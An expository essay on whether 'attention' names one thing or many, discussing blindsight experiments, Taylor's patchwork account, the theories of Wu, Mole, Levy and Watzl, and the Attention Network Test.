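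People make this response faster when an unseen disc matches the ring and slower when it doesn't. Each of these trials contained one disc that matched the rings and one that didn't, so the arrow's direction would have mattered only if it affected how the subjects processed the discs. All four subjects responded faster when the arrow pointed to the matching disc. Afterwards they denied having seen any discs, and were astonished when the experimenters slowed the display down and showed them the discs. They might have seen the discs and forgotten them, so Kentridge and colleagues also asked them to pick which of two displays contained discs. None of them did better than chance over 1,400 trials.

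The researchers concluded that people can attend to something without being aware of it. Robert Kentridge, who led this work, defines attention as using information to help with a task when many stimuli might be relevant, which involves ignoring those that aren't. Taylor thinks the experimenters must have meant something even narrower, because their conclusion would not have been new if "attention" covered any selection of information, even by eye movements. They needed a concept of fairly high-level selection that left open whether the subject was aware of what was selected.

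### Prinz and Kentridge on unseen discs

The philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that GY attended to the discs. He and Felipe De Brigard hold that attention is necessary and sufficient for perception to become conscious, so a case of attention without awareness would refute their view. Prinz defines attention as the process that makes information available to working memory, the short-term store whose contents people can report, reason about and act on deliberately. GY could not report the discs, so by this definition he was not attending to them.

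Taylor points out that experiments like these could never count against Prinz. Experimenters establish that subjects are unaware of something by asking whether they saw it. Subjects who say no cannot report it, so Prinz's definition implies that they did not attend to it. By Kentridge's definition, the same subjects did attend, because the cue helped them use information about one disc rather than another. Taylor concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about the meaning of "attention".

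Prinz defines attention as whatever makes information available to working memory. He argues that this is the simplest explanation for why information always becomes available to working memory in the cases people ordinarily call attention. Taylor doubts that everyday usage matches one psychological process so neatly. Even if it did, he sees no reason for Kentridge to follow it.

Taylor (2023) explains in *Attention as a patchwork concept* that each definition suits its author's project. Prinz wants to distinguish conscious from unconscious perception, so a concept of attention that applies to unseen discs is no use to him. Kentridge wants to find out whether attention and awareness can occur separately, so he needs a sign of attention that doesn't depend on what subjects say they saw.

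Part of the dispute is empirical. Prinz explains GY's faster responses by what he calls orienting. For example, cells in the visual areas of the brain may narrow the regions they respond to, so that more of them represent the cued place. Taylor correctly replies that this would count as attention by Kentridge's definition. But researchers can also ask whether the process that sped up GY's responses is the same one at work when people with normal sight follow an arrow to a disc they can see. If it is, findings about one should carry over to the other, even if Prinz and Kentridge still disagree about whether to call it attention.

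### Executive attention and alerting

Posner and his colleague Mary Rothbart use "executive attention" for the mechanisms that resolve conflicts among thoughts, feelings and responses. They use it to explain self-control, including how children learn to regulate their emotions. In the Attention Network Test, they measure it by how much more slowly a person responds to an arrow when the arrows beside it point the other way. They use a separate term, "orienting", for selecting information from the senses. Psychologists who study self-control need a concept that covers conflict and control, and Taylor argues that this concept does not include selection.

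Posner and Rothbart say they use this test to measure conflict resolution, although people taking it must also select the middle arrow and ignore its neighbours. Taylor argues that what matters is what the researchers want to measure, since every task in experimental psychology requires selection of some kind. People who memorise a list of words from a screen have to select the words, but nobody concludes that memory is a form of selection.

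This blocks the inference from "the task requires selection" to "the concept is about selection". But the objector has a better argument in this case, because selecting the middle arrow over its neighbours resolves the conflict. It is harder to describe suppressing a burst of anger as selection, though Posner and Rothbart also treat that as executive attention. Taylor answers that conflict resolution needn't be defined in other terms, and that only someone already committed to selection as the essence of attention would insist on it. Still, how psychologists define a term doesn't settle which process their subjects use.

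"Alerting" means reaching and keeping a state of high sensitivity to incoming stimuli. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder often find this hard, and psychologists use the term in research on the disorder. Someone can be alert before anything happens, so Taylor describes alerting as a disposition, a readiness to respond, whereas Kentridge's subjects were actively using information to do a task. Some researchers who work with rats and mice call the sensitivity involved in alerting "non-selective attention". Taylor argues that even if alertness is a readiness to select, the concept differs from the other two, because being ready to select something is not the same as selecting it.

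He also argues that the concepts pick out different abilities, because experimenters can vary them separately. If conflicting arrows appear without warning, the subject has to resolve a conflict without having been alerted. This shows that the concepts are different, since they apply in different conditions, but it is weaker evidence that the abilities are separate. An experimenter can also vary a picture's size and brightness independently, though people perceive both with the same eyes and much of the same brain.

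### Would a general definition be any use?

A monist could accept all of this and look for a more general concept that covers the three. Taylor admits that he can't refute this, since a monist can always keep looking, but he argues that the search is pointless because each concept is useful for being specific. Researchers on self-control, for example, need to distinguish conflict resolution from readiness, and a definition that covered both would have to leave out what distinguishes them. He compares it to defining a species as "a group of organisms", which might cover every species concept that biologists use but would be too vague to help them.

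Taylor thinks psychologists don't need a general concept of attention, because they could make a claim about all three kinds by listing them. He adds that monists have to believe in a concept that is central to psychology even though psychologists never state it and many deny that it exists, and that it is simpler to accept what psychologists say.

However, "a group of organisms" is an unusually empty example. "Vertebrate" is also much more general than "frog" or "horse", and a biologist who studies frogs still needs the narrower word. Yet biologists discover things about vertebrates in general and expect them to hold for species that nobody has examined, which a list of known vertebrates would not justify. Taylor shows that a general concept of attention could not replace the specific ones. But the general concept would be useless only if there were also nothing worth discovering about all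 the kinds of attention together, and we can't establish that from how psychologists define their terms. Wu looks at much the same research and concludes that psychologists do share a general conception of attention.

### Hardness, and a concept made of patches

Taylor (2023) asks why a concept comes to have several meanings, using hardness as his model. To measure the hardness of a metal, engineers press something into it with a known force and measure the dent. A shallower dent means a harder metal. Rubber springs back and keeps almost no dent, so by this test it would be harder than steel. Engineers therefore measure rubber with a different instrument, a durometer.

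Hardness tests also measure different properties in different materials. In steel, they measure yield strength, which is how much stress the metal can take before it deforms permanently. In rubber, they measure Young's modulus, which is how strongly a material resists being stretched or squeezed. In ceramics, they measure how fast the material wears away when rubbed with dry sand. Philosophers of science call a concept like this a patchwork. Each meaning, or subconcept, is a patch that suits one kind of material, and none of them is the correct meaning of "hardness". Philosophers have also described species, homology (similarity through common ancestry) and the chemist's concept of gold as patchworks.

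On Taylor's account, a concept is a patchwork if it has at least two subconcepts that differ in at least one of four respects: the scale at which researchers work, how they measure or manipulate the thing, the property that makes something count as an instance, and what the subconcept applies to. He finds three subconcepts of attention.

| | Adults in the cueing task | Infants | Brain imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
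| Scale | the whole person | the whole person | activity in two areas of visual cortex |
| Method | cue a place and time the responses | show several objects and track the eyes | scan the brain while the person attends |
| What counts as attending | a faster response to the target after a valid cue | fixing the gaze on one object and not the others | the pattern of activity already matched to a place |
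| Who attends, and to what | adults, to the targets | infants, to the objects they look at | adults, to parts of a display |

Taylor attributes the differences between experiments to what researchers want to know and what limits them. Infants can't follow an instruction to keep looking at the centre and attend to where an arrow points, so researchers watch their eyes. In one experiment, six-month-olds saw a ring of pictures that included a human face among things such as birds and alarm clocks, and researchers recorded where the infants looked and for how long. Other researchers measure infants' attention by changes in heart rate. Researchers who study bees record which stimuli the bees fly towards.

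In the brain-imaging study, Ritobrato Datta and Edgar DeYoe wanted a sign of attention that did not depend on behaviour. They had people look at the bullseye of a dartboard-like display while attending to one segment after another. For each segment, they recorded the activity in V1 and V2, two areas of visual cortex. Each person then secretly chose a segment to attend to, and the experimenters identified it correctly from the scans alone every time. Extra activity in these areas has to match a pattern recorded earlier, when the experimenters knew where the person was attending, because it can have causes other than attention.

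### One subject, two verdicts

Taylor argues that these are different concepts of attention, not three ways of measuring one thing. The subconcepts apply to different cases, so they cannot have the same meaning, and two of them can conflict even when applied to the same person in the same experiment. Suppose a woman doing the cueing task keeps her eyes on the central mark throughout. An arrow points left, a target appears on the left, and she responds faster than she does after an invalid cue. She attended to the target by the standard for adults, but not by the standard for infants, because she never looked at it. Now suppose a man looks straight at the target but doesn't press the button. He attended by the infant standard but not by the adult one, since without a response there is no reaction-time advantage.

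But two measures of the same thing can also conflict. If a forehead thermometer and an oral thermometer give different readings, a doctor suspects that one of them is wrong, not that there are two concepts of fever. Similarly, a psychologist could say that the woman's gaze is a poor sign of her attention, since adults can attend to things without looking at them, and that researchers rely on gaze in infants because they have few other measures to use.

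The comparison with hardness is weakest here. With steel, the depth of the dent is the measurement and yield strength is the property measured. Taylor treats the reaction-time advantage as both what experimenters record and what makes a person count as attending. But experimenters look for other explanations of the advantage, which they would have no reason to do if it were all they meant by "attention". In the orientation experiment with GY, Kentridge and colleagues checked whether he had become faster only by becoming less accurate, and credited the improvement to attention after ruling that out. In their 2008 paper, they call the advantage an "index" of attention, which suggests that it is a sign of attention rather than attention itself.

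Fuentes and Valle-Inclán (2026), in *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access*, showed people a brief cue in one eye, then a letter in the same eye or the other. Mirrors merged the two eyes' images, so people couldn't reliably tell which eye had received the cue or the letter. They responded faster when both went to the same eye, but only when the letter came 100 milliseconds after the cue. The researchers concluded that information people are not conscious of can direct their attention.

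Gayet (2026), in *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*, accepts the result but not the explanation. A flash in one eye makes that eye dominant for a moment, so the brain processes whatever that eye sees next more strongly. This effect peaks after about 85 to 100 milliseconds and has mostly gone by 200 or 300, which fits the timing of the advantage fairly well. The fit is worse at 50 milliseconds, when the eye should already be dominant but the experimenters found no advantage. Gayet suggests that the cue also made people more alert, most of all at 100 milliseconds, and that this made the difference easier to detect. He acknowledges that eye dominance would count as attention if "attention" covered any unequal distribution of processing, but he thinks researchers normally treat the two as distinct.

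Taylor could answer that his criterion requires a cue to a place, whereas this cue was to an eye. But Gayet asks for evidence that a faster response reflects attention and not an earlier change in sensory strength, and it would make sense to ask the same about cues to places. Datta and DeYoe also tested their brain-scan method by comparing its results with what people later said they had secretly attended to. They assumed that the scans and the reports concerned the same thing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that brain imaging gave "attention" a new meaning.

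Taylor can accept some of this. He allows that the subconcepts may all be more precise versions of one broad idea, such as mental selection by the subject, and says that this is compatible with a patchwork. He is right, because his definition of a patchwork is easy to satisfy. If a difference in method is enough, "temperature" is a patchwork too, since people measure it with mercury and with infrared sensors. Such a weak definition makes the patchwork account more plausible, but it also means that a monist could accept the account.

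### What practice leaves open

Researchers' definitions, their experimental designs and the alternatives they try to exclude are good evidence of which concepts they use. On this evidence, Taylor has a strong case that researchers mean different things by "attention", especially for executive attention and alerting, which they define and measure separately. His case that the meaning also differs between studies of reaction times, gaze and brain activity is weaker, because the researchers themselves seem to treat these measures as evidence of attention.

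How researchers use the word "attention" doesn't reveal what attention is. In the early nineteenth century, scientists had different names and tests for electricity from batteries, friction, magnets and electric fish. Some suspected that these were different things, until Michael Faraday compared their effects in the 1830s and concluded that they were the same. Jewellers, by contrast, used the single word "jade" for a green stone that turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A careful study of how people used these words would have described their concepts accurately but given a misleading picture of electricity and jade themselves. Taylor acknowledges this limit, saying that he is analysing the concept of attention and takes no position on whether attention itself necessarily involves selection.

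### Keeping the word for the sake of new experiments

An eliminativist can accept that every subconcept of attention is useful and still drop the word they share. Taylor had some sympathy with this view in his thesis, but by 2023 he thought the general concept was useful in its own right, and he again used hardness as his model. Engineers who want to measure the hardness of a new material already know that, roughly, they should act on it physically and see how it resists. Nobody has to write this method down, and it applies to every kind of hardness, though each test carries it out differently.

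Taylor thinks "attention" gives psychologists the same sort of guidance, which is to provide a range of information and find a way to measure which of it the subject selects. Someone who wants to study attention in a new setting starts with this idea, then chooses a method and a criterion to suit the study's purpose and limits. The alternatives are places in the cueing task, pictures for infants, and segments of the dartboard for people in the scanner. He argues that if psychologists dropped the general concept, they would lose the starting point from which they develop the subconcepts that eliminativists want to keep.

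Some philosophers think attention need not involve selection, for instance when someone attends to a whole scene without picking out any part of it. Taylor can accept this, because he claims only that selection is part of how psychologists test for attention.

The eliminativist can reply that the guidance doesn't contain the word "attention". Hommel and colleagues, who want to study selection processes directly, could follow the instruction "Offer alternatives and measure which one the subject selects" without adding anything to it. Taylor might answer that "selection" alone is too broad, since a machine that sorts gum balls by size selects them without attending to them, an example he takes from Wu. But a psychologist can exclude the machine by specifying selection by a person or animal for the sake of a task. At most, Taylor has shown that the word "attention" led researchers to this instruction,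 and they may no longer need the word now that they have the instruction.

The instruction also covers tasks that psychologists don't classify as tests of attention. In a recognition test, for example, the subject picks out the familiar face from several, and psychologists call that a test of memory. In 2018, Taylor himself argued that every experimental task requires selection, so its presence in a task does not show what the task is about. For the same reason, selection is a poor guide to designing tests of attention in particular.

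Taylor's 2023 account also covers too little. Its three subconcepts all concern where someone directs visual attention, and they leave out executive attention and alerting, which were central to his 2018 argument. Executive attention can be made to fit, since the middle arrow and its neighbours are alternatives of a kind, although experimenters measure how much the neighbours slow the response, not which arrow the subject selected. Alerting fits badly, because an experimenter can measure it by sounding a warning before a single light and timing how quickly someone presses a single button, a task with nothing to choose between. Taylor says that the general concept may have other roles, but the role he describes belongs to selective attention and gives psychologists no reason to use the same word for alertness.

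Datta and DeYoe's brain-imaging study suggests a better reason for keeping a general word. They could use button presses to interpret the scans only because they assumed that both were signs of the same thing. Researchers who compare infants' gaze with adults' reaction times need a similar assumption, and "attention" is a convenient name for what the measures are supposed to have in common. Whether the assumption is true depends on how people's minds and brains work.

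## Theories that give attention one nature

Datta and DeYoe treated button presses and brain scans as signs of the same thing. In *We know what attention is!*, the philosopher Wayne Wu (2024) argues that psychologists are entitled to do this because their standard tasks all rely on one conception of attention. He is replying to people who say that nobody knows what attention is, that it is too many things, or that it doesn't exist. He finds no fault with the experiments, but he thinks several common claims scientists make about attention contradict one another when combined into a single theory.

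### Wu on what the tasks have in common

The attention entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which draws on Wu's paper, gives examples of conflicting claims. Some psychologists equate attention with a resource, such as mental effort, while others say that attention uses a resource. These claims conflict because a thing is not the same as what it uses, just as a car is not petrol. Some also equate attention with a mechanism, such as a spotlight in the visual system that joins features into objects, while others treat it as something that mechanisms produce. Experiments don't easily decide between such claims. If people respond more slowly when a resource runs low, one theorist will say that they had less attention, and another that their attention had less of the resource to use.

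Wu looks instead at what experimenters ask people to do. In dichotic listening, which Colin Cherry used in 1953, people hear a different stream of speech in each ear and repeat one stream aloud, so they have to select its words. Visual search and the retro-cue task also require people to select something in order to respond. In each task, the experimenter assumes that anyone who mentally selects something in order to do the task is attending to it. Without this assumption, the experimenter would have little reason to treat the results as evidence about attention.

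Wu's definition generalises from these tasks. People attend to a target when they mentally select it to guide their behaviour, and kinds of attention differ in how people select, what they select and what they do with it.

| Case | How the person attends | To what | For what response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dichotic listening | by hearing | the words in one ear | repeating them |
| Visual search | by sight | an item in the display | deciding whether it is the target |
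| Retro-cue task | in working memory | a remembered circle | judging whether it has changed |
| Keeping watch | by sight | a place | being ready to act there |
| Mind-wandering | in thought, automatically | a passing thought | following it |

On this view, people in the cueing task and the retro-cue task do the same thing in different modes. The response can also be involuntary, as when a loud bang makes someone turn round.

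Defining attention as selection alone would be too broad. Light-sensitive cells in the retina select light of particular wavelengths for further processing, and nobody calls that attention. Wu's gum-ball machine isn't attending either, even if it treats each size of ball differently. Wu therefore requires that a subject do the selecting, and do it mentally. The definition would be circular if "mentally" meant "by attending". Wu can avoid this by using the list of modes, so that selection is mental when someone does it by seeing, hearing, remembering or thinking.

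The tasks, though, suggest only that selecting something to guide behaviour is enough for attention, and Wu defends only this claim in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*. A monist also needs to show that there is no attention without such selection. Wu's weaker claim survives Taylor's example of memorising a list of words, since he can say that people attend to the words while they memorise them. A more serious worry is that experimenters may assume less than he thinks. They could believe that selecting a target usually goes with attending to it in their tasks, but not that it always must.

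### One function, many mechanisms

In *Does Anyone Know What Attention Is?*, Wu defines attention as selecting targets to guide behaviour. He places this definition at the first of three levels that the vision scientist David Marr used to explain mental abilities: what an ability is for, the steps by which a system achieves it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Researchers then take one task at a time, model how people get from the stimulus to the response, and look for the brain activity that carries out the modelled steps. The mechanisms they find for listening may have little in common with those for remembering, but this would not count against the definition, because different mechanisms can serve the same function.

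The encyclopedia entry illustrates the idea with Buridan's donkey, which stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because nothing favours either. The donkey could decide on the left-hand bale, or sunlight on one bale could catch its eye. In both cases the donkey selects a bale and eats, but an intention settles the competition in the first, and a map in the brain that ranks places by how much they stand out settles it in the second.

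Aaron Henry thinks Wu's account leaves the agent's role unclear. Someone at a tool bench could pick up any of several tools and use each in several ways, and on Wu's account attention settles which tool guides which movement. In *Attention as Selection for Action*, Henry asks whether attending is itself an action. If it is, it seems to need a further act of attention to guide it, and so on without end. If it is only a reflex, the agent contributes nothing to what she does. In *Wu, Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu calls attention a part of action, which offers a way out of the regress. Reaching for a hammer begins with selecting the hammer, so no separate act has to come first. That doesn't explain what makes the selection the agent's own, and Henry prefers to see attention as the selectiveness with which people guide whatever they are doing.

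### Attention as a way of doing things

Henry's proposal is close to the theory of Christopher Mole, who denies that attention is a process. Mole's view, which philosophers call adverbialism, is that to attend is to do something attentively, and this is why he compares attention with haste. Saran's *Does Mole’s Argument That Cognitive Processes Fail to Suffice for Attention Fail?* explains that he also compares it with paperweights. A pebble and a lump of brass can both be paperweights because of how someone uses them. A list of materials would not distinguish paperweights from other things, since most pebbles aren't used to hold down paper.

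Mole calls the attentive manner of doing a task cognitive unison. People do a task attentively if none of the mental resources they could knowingly devote to it is busy with something else. He compares this to an orchestra, which plays in unison when none of its members is playing a different tune. Mole thinks attention isn't located in any one part of the brain, just as unison isn't located in any one part of the orchestra. People can do any task attentively, as an orchestra can play any tune in unison, so he can cover listening, arithmetic and driving without finding a mechanism they share.

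His argument that attention is not a process runs as follows:

1. If attention is a cognitive process, then any two events that involve the same cognitive processes are either both cases of attention or both not.
2. Some events that involve feature binding, the joining of features such as colour and shape, are cases of attention.
3. Some events that involve the same feature binding are not.
4. So attention is not a cognitive process.

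The evidence for the third premise comes from patients with spatial neglect. Figures on the neglected side can still affect their later responses in ways that depend on the figures' meaning. The figures can also produce visual illusions that arise only if the brain has joined their parts. Mole infers that these patients bind features they are not attending to.

In his second example, people who have to produce random numbers keep switching strategies, because any one strategy soon produces a pattern. This switching is part of attending to the task, but if people start switching in the same way when they are supposed to be calculating a series, their attention is slipping.

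### Replies on behalf of processes

Yair Levy argues in *Is Attending a Mental Process?* (2019) that the switching example fails because a distracted person is still attending to something, so the change of circumstances alters the object of attention without ending attention. This is a good answer to the example of the strategies, but it doesn't apply to the neglect patients, who seem not to attend to the figures at all. Kentridge's experiments give some reason to doubt even that, because GY attended to things he didn't see. A patient's failure to notice a figure therefore doesn't prove that the patient didn't attend to it.

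Sebastian Watzl uses distraction to object to Mole's theory of cognitive unison, which defines attention as the absence of distraction. Watzl's review of Mole's 2011 book, *Attention is Cognitive Unison*, describes someone whose attention drifts to a sound at the window. People ordinarily call this a movement of attention, yet the person isn't doing anything attentively. Mole and Henry suggest that distraction might be like counterfeit money, which can do some of what money does without being money. They also set out Henry's alternative, that distracted attention is defective attention, much as a false belief is a defective belief. Henry's version fits everyday speech better, but it is hard to combine with Mole's definition.

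Saran objects to Mole's argument itself, claiming first that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. The supposed counterexample has two processes of attention, P and Q. P occurs with attention in one event and without it in another, while Q occurs with attention in a third. But a counterexample needs true premises, and Mole's first premise is false there, because the first two events share P and only one of them is a case of attention. In 2024 Mole defended the argument as valid, and he seems to be right on this point.

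The other objection is stronger. Nerve fibres called C-fibres fire when people are in pain, but the same fibres firing in a dish would not be pain, because pain needs the rest of a working brain. Saran thinks that feature binding is likewise only the most noticeable part of what makes up an episode of attention. Mole's first premise is plausible if "the same processes" means everything that makes up the episode, but his third is plausible only if the phrase means binding alone, since a neglect patient's brain differs from a healthy one in other ways. The argument works only if the phrase has the same meaning throughout.

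Mole anticipated a version of this reply. He thinks that if his opponents keep adding conditions, they will end up with something too complicated to be attention, which is sometimes simple. Watzl answers that the larger process could be a single thing the person does, or a competition across the whole brain, with feature binding as a part of it. So Mole's argument works against theories that identify attention with one specific mechanism, but it is much weaker against theories that identify it with a larger process.

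Levy also proposes a more general process, of which feature binding and strategy switching would be species. Mole's 2024 reply rules this out, along with two similar proposals. One is that attention is a disjunction of binding, switching and other listed processes, as jade is either jadeite or nephrite. The other is that attention is a determinable, related to particular processes as red is to scarlet and crimson. On all three proposals, every case of binding would be a case of attention, just as any spaniel is a dog, any piece of jadeite is jade, and anything scarlet is red, which contradicts Mole's third premise.

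Levy might instead choose listening and looking as species of attention, since he holds that nobody can listen, look or observe without attending at least a little. He also uses such activities to argue against adverbialism, the view that attending is a manner of doing something. On that view, a learner who watches her instructor drive must be doing something she could also do without attending, but she can't observe without attending. Mole answers that her task is learning to drive, which she can do inattentively. But people also observe scenery for its own sake, with no further task.

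Levy thinks psychologists trying to explain attention have been looking for the wrong kind of process. Listening to crickets is an activity, like pushing a cart, whereas feature binding is an accomplishment, like writing a letter. Someone who stops pushing a cart halfway has still pushed it, but someone who stops halfway through a letter has not written it. Binding has a similar end point, when the visual system has joined the features. This grammatical distinction seems right, but it doesn't rule out binding as an explanation of attention. Eating is an activity made up of bites, each with its own end, and a long series of bindings could make up an activity in the same way.

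Mole presents adverbialism as a claim about the essence of attention, which he thinks is hard to restate in terms of what is possible or necessary. Every closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles, but one can still ask which of these features makes it a triangle. Similarly, a process might always accompany attention without being what attention is. This protects Mole's view, but it also means that brain research could hardly decide between him and Levy. Watzl doubts that the distinction between process and manner is clear enough to matter so much, since walking seems to be both a process and a manner of getting about. He adds that attending could be a process at the level of the person and consist of brain events that happen in a certain manner.

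Saran points out that even a successful argument would leave monism unproved. It would show that if attention has one nature, that nature is found in what people do rather than in the underlying processes. But concentration, absorption and vigilance might still be different things that people do.

### Priorities and availability

Watzl's theory makes attention an activity of the person. In *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, he describes it as regulating priority structures, which rank the parts of someone's current mental life against one another. Someone can organise what they see around the text in front of them, then around the colour of a window. As he explains in *Structures of the Mind*, this changes only the relations between the parts. Sights, sounds and thoughts can all be ranked, so the theory covers a wide range of cases. Watzl thinks that attention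 exists because people need to adjust their behaviour flexibly as they and the world change. In *What attention is. The priority structure account* (2022), he agrees with James that everyone knows what attention is, on the ground that psychologists and neuroscientists did not introduce the concept as a theoretical one.

Jesse Prinz looks for attention's single nature in the brain. He defines attention as what makes information available to working memory, then looks for the brain areas that do this and the property that enables them to do it. His answer is gamma synchrony, in which neurons fire together in a fast rhythm. Wu, Mole and Watzl could all accept that attention involves different mechanisms in different cases, but that would be a serious problem for Prinz.

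### Taylor's objections

Taylor (2015) argues in *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention* that all four theories fail. He sets two conditions for a theory that claims to give the nature of attention. It must include every clear case and exclude everything that clearly isn't attention, though it may decide borderline cases either way. It must also not explain attention in terms that presuppose it.

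Taylor argues against Prinz using the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Most people who have this belief rarely think about it, but it is always available to working memory, because they could use it whenever they needed to. By Prinz's definition, they have been attending to it for years. Prinz might answer that unused beliefs involve no gamma synchrony and so are not really available. Taylor replies that this reverses the argument. Prinz identified availability with gamma synchrony because he found gamma synchrony wherever information was available, so an available belief without it would remove his reason for the identification. Prinz could instead restrict his definition to information that someone is currently perceiving, but then he would have to explain attention to thoughts in some other way.

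Taylor raises a similar problem for Wu's earlier definition, on which attention is the selection of an input that guides an action. People who buy a can of soup act partly on the belief that they have a can-opener at home. The belief guides the purchase, yet they aren't attending to the can-opener. Wu can answer that they respond to the can, not to the belief, and this answer is easier to give on his later definition, which describes attention as selecting a target to respond to. He still needs to distinguish a belief that guides action in the background from one that a person recalls to answer a question, since he counts recall as attention.

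Mole's theory gives strange results about driving. A driver who uses only 10 per cent of her mental resources on the road and leaves the rest idle has no distractions, so by Mole's definition she is driving attentively. Another driver uses 95 per cent on the road and 5 per cent on vaguely thinking about dinner. She drives much better, but by the same definition she isn't attending to the road at all. Mole could say that she attends to the combined task of driving and thinking about dinner, but it is odd to deny that she attends to either part. Requiring only that people use some resources on a task doesn't help, because people would then attend to walking whenever they walk. This objection seems to be the most damaging of the four. A sleepy person with an empty mind has no distractions and so would count as attentive, yet sleepiness is one of the most common reasons for failing to pay attention.

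Taylor accuses Watzl of circularity. In 2011 Watzl explained attention by saying that some experiences are central in consciousness and others peripheral, but he didn't define "peripheral". Taylor can't see what it means for an experience to be peripheral except that the person is attending more to something else. Watzl's later talk of priority raises the same question. He could answer it by saying what priority does, for instance that experiences with higher priority have more influence on what the person does next. That would remove the circularity and bring his view much closer to Wu's.

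Taylor concludes that the word "attention", like the word "game", covers things that resemble one another in various ways without all sharing one property. Each of the four theories would then describe some cases correctly. He doesn't claim to have refuted monism, and the four objections together don't amount to a general objection to it. They mostly concern how a definition is worded, and Wu's later wording already avoids much of the objection to his theory.

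### Alertness and diffuse attention

Alertness is harder for these theories to deal with, because psychologists count it as a variety of attention, yet people can be alert before there is anything to select. Taylor says that none of the four theorists can include it, and that they would have to tell psychologists that the classification is wrong.

Monists can respond by finding a target for alertness or by excluding it from attention. Wu's scheme covers some alertness, since a lifeguard who watches a stretch of water selects a place in order to be ready. It works less well when a warning tone makes people readier for any signal from anywhere, because they have no particular target.

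Leaving alertness out is easier to defend than Taylor suggests. As in the comparison with petrol, alertness may be something that attention needs in order to work well. Sleepy people also remember badly, but nobody calls wakefulness a form of memory. Scientists do sometimes correct their categories in this way, as naturalists did when they stopped counting whales as fish, but the naturalists had evidence that whales breathe air and suckle their young. A monist needs comparable evidence that alertness works differently from selection, and a definition of attention can't provide it.

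Diffuse attention, as when someone takes in a whole landscape without picking out any part, is less of a problem. Wu can say that the target is the whole view, which the person selects over the conversation going on behind them. But his theory also requires a response, and if simply enjoying the view counts as one, it is hard to think of an experience that wouldn't. Watzl holds that attention can be more or less dispersed, and he could describe this case as a ranking in which the parts of the scene have nearly equal priority. Mole has the least trouble, because people who do nothing but enjoy the view are in cognitive unison.

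### A shared function and the category of vehicles

Even if Wu is right that every case of attention has the same function, attention might still not be a natural kind. Vehicles also share a function, since bicycles, ferries and lorries all carry people or goods, and the category is useful to insurers and people who write traffic laws. But an engineer who studies ferry engines learns nothing about bicycle chains. The findings that do hold for all vehicles, such as that heavier ones are harder to stop, hold for anything that moves.

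Some findings about attention also carry over between Wu's cases. For example, a valid cue helps people in both the cueing task and the retro-cue task. This is weak evidence that the two tasks involve the same kind of thing, because people generally choose better when someone tells them which item matters. The evidence would be stronger if whatever changed one effect also changed the other. The encyclopedia entry itself suggests that theories and experiments may benefit from being as specific as possible about the mode of attention, which is sensible but implies that most of the useful findings will be about narrower categories.

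A shared function can still be a reason to expect a shared mechanism when there are few ways to perform it. Lenses evolved separately in several groups of animals because there are few other ways to form a bright, sharp image. If there are also few good ways to select one target from many, the brain may use the same method for both sights and memories. The obvious candidate is biased competition, which the encyclopedia entry proposes as a starting point for explaining dichotic listening. Mole and Henry adopt it too, but read it as a form of adverbialism, in which attention is the dominance that a stimulus gains when it wins the competition. If competition works in much the same way across Wu's cases, attention is a better category than "vehicle", though its boundaries may not match the ones psychologists now draw.

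Wu uses "attention" for the selection itself and leaves its mechanisms to experiment. Since one function can have many mechanisms, his view is about as close to that of Hommel and colleagues, who propose studying selection processes directly, as it is to Anderson's. *What is attention?* (Krauzlis and colleagues, 2021) defines attention as the evolved brain processes that lead to adaptive and effective selection of behaviour. A discovery that listening and remembering use different circuits would not refute any of these views.

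They would still disagree about whether the function deserves the name "attention". Taylor would still object that the definition leaves out alertness, and Mole and Levy would still disagree about whether attending is a process. Psychologists care more about whether a person who is good at following one voice in a crowd will also be good at ignoring a misleading arrow. None of the definitions can answer that, even though both are cases of selecting something to guide behaviour.

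## Whether people who do well on one attention test do well on others

If following a voice, searching a display and resisting a misleading arrow all depend on a single ability, people who do well on one of these tasks should tend to do well on the others. If each task depends on a separate ability, scores on the three should be only weakly correlated. Psychologists can measure these correlations without first agreeing on a definition of attention.

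A correlation of 0 between two tests means that people's scores on one don't help predict their scores on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that scores on one predict scores on the other perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between people on one test that their scores on the other account for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the differences.

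### Three scores from one test

Michael Posner and Steven Petersen proposed in 1990 that attention depends on three networks of brain areas, one each for alerting, orienting and executive attention. Fan, McCandliss, Posner and colleagues (2002), in *Testing the Efficiency and Independence of Attentional Networks*, designed the half-hour Attention Network Test to measure how well each network works in a single person. The test combines the cueing task with the conflict between arrows that Posner and Rothbart use to study self-control.

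The subject looks at a cross in the middle of a screen. A row of five figures appears just above or below it, and the subject presses a key to report which way the middle arrow points. The figures on either side are arrows pointing the same way (congruent), arrows pointing the opposite way (incongruent) or plain lines. Half a second before the row appears, the subject sees either no cue, an asterisk on the cross, asterisks both above and below the cross, or one asterisk above or below the cross that always marks where the row will be.

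Three subtractions turn the response times into scores.

| Score | Subtraction | Average in 40 adults | Correlation between two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting | no cue minus double cue | 47 milliseconds | 0.52 |
| Orienting | centre cue minus location cue | 51 milliseconds | 0.61 |
| Executive attention | incongruent minus congruent arrows | 84 milliseconds | 0.77 |

The double cue warns the subject that the row is coming but doesn't indicate where, so any gain in speed over having no cue should come from readiness alone. Both the centre cue and the location cue give a warning, but only the location cue lets the subject prepare for a particular place. Subtracting the reaction time in one condition from that in the other removes whatever the two have in common, such as the time it takes to press a key.

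Fan and colleagues tested 40 adults aged 20 to 44 twice in one day. Alerting and orienting scores correlated at 0.08, alerting and executive scores at 0.05, and orienting and executive scores at −0.12. None of these correlations differed reliably from zero. The researchers concluded that the test measures "functionally orthogonal constructs", meaning abilities that vary independently.

Forty people are too few to support such a strong conclusion. With a sample that small, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.2 or more in either direction, and the observed correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.38. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strong link between the scores, but a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

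### Networks that affect one another

Fan and colleagues also noticed that the cues changed how much the misleading arrows slowed people down. By their averages, the delay was 75 milliseconds with no cue and 69 after a location cue, but 95 after a centre or double cue, which warned people without showing where the target would appear. They suggested that people who have had no warning respond more cautiously, and that the extra time helps them deal with the conflict. A version for seven-year-olds, with fish in place of arrows, did not show this pattern.

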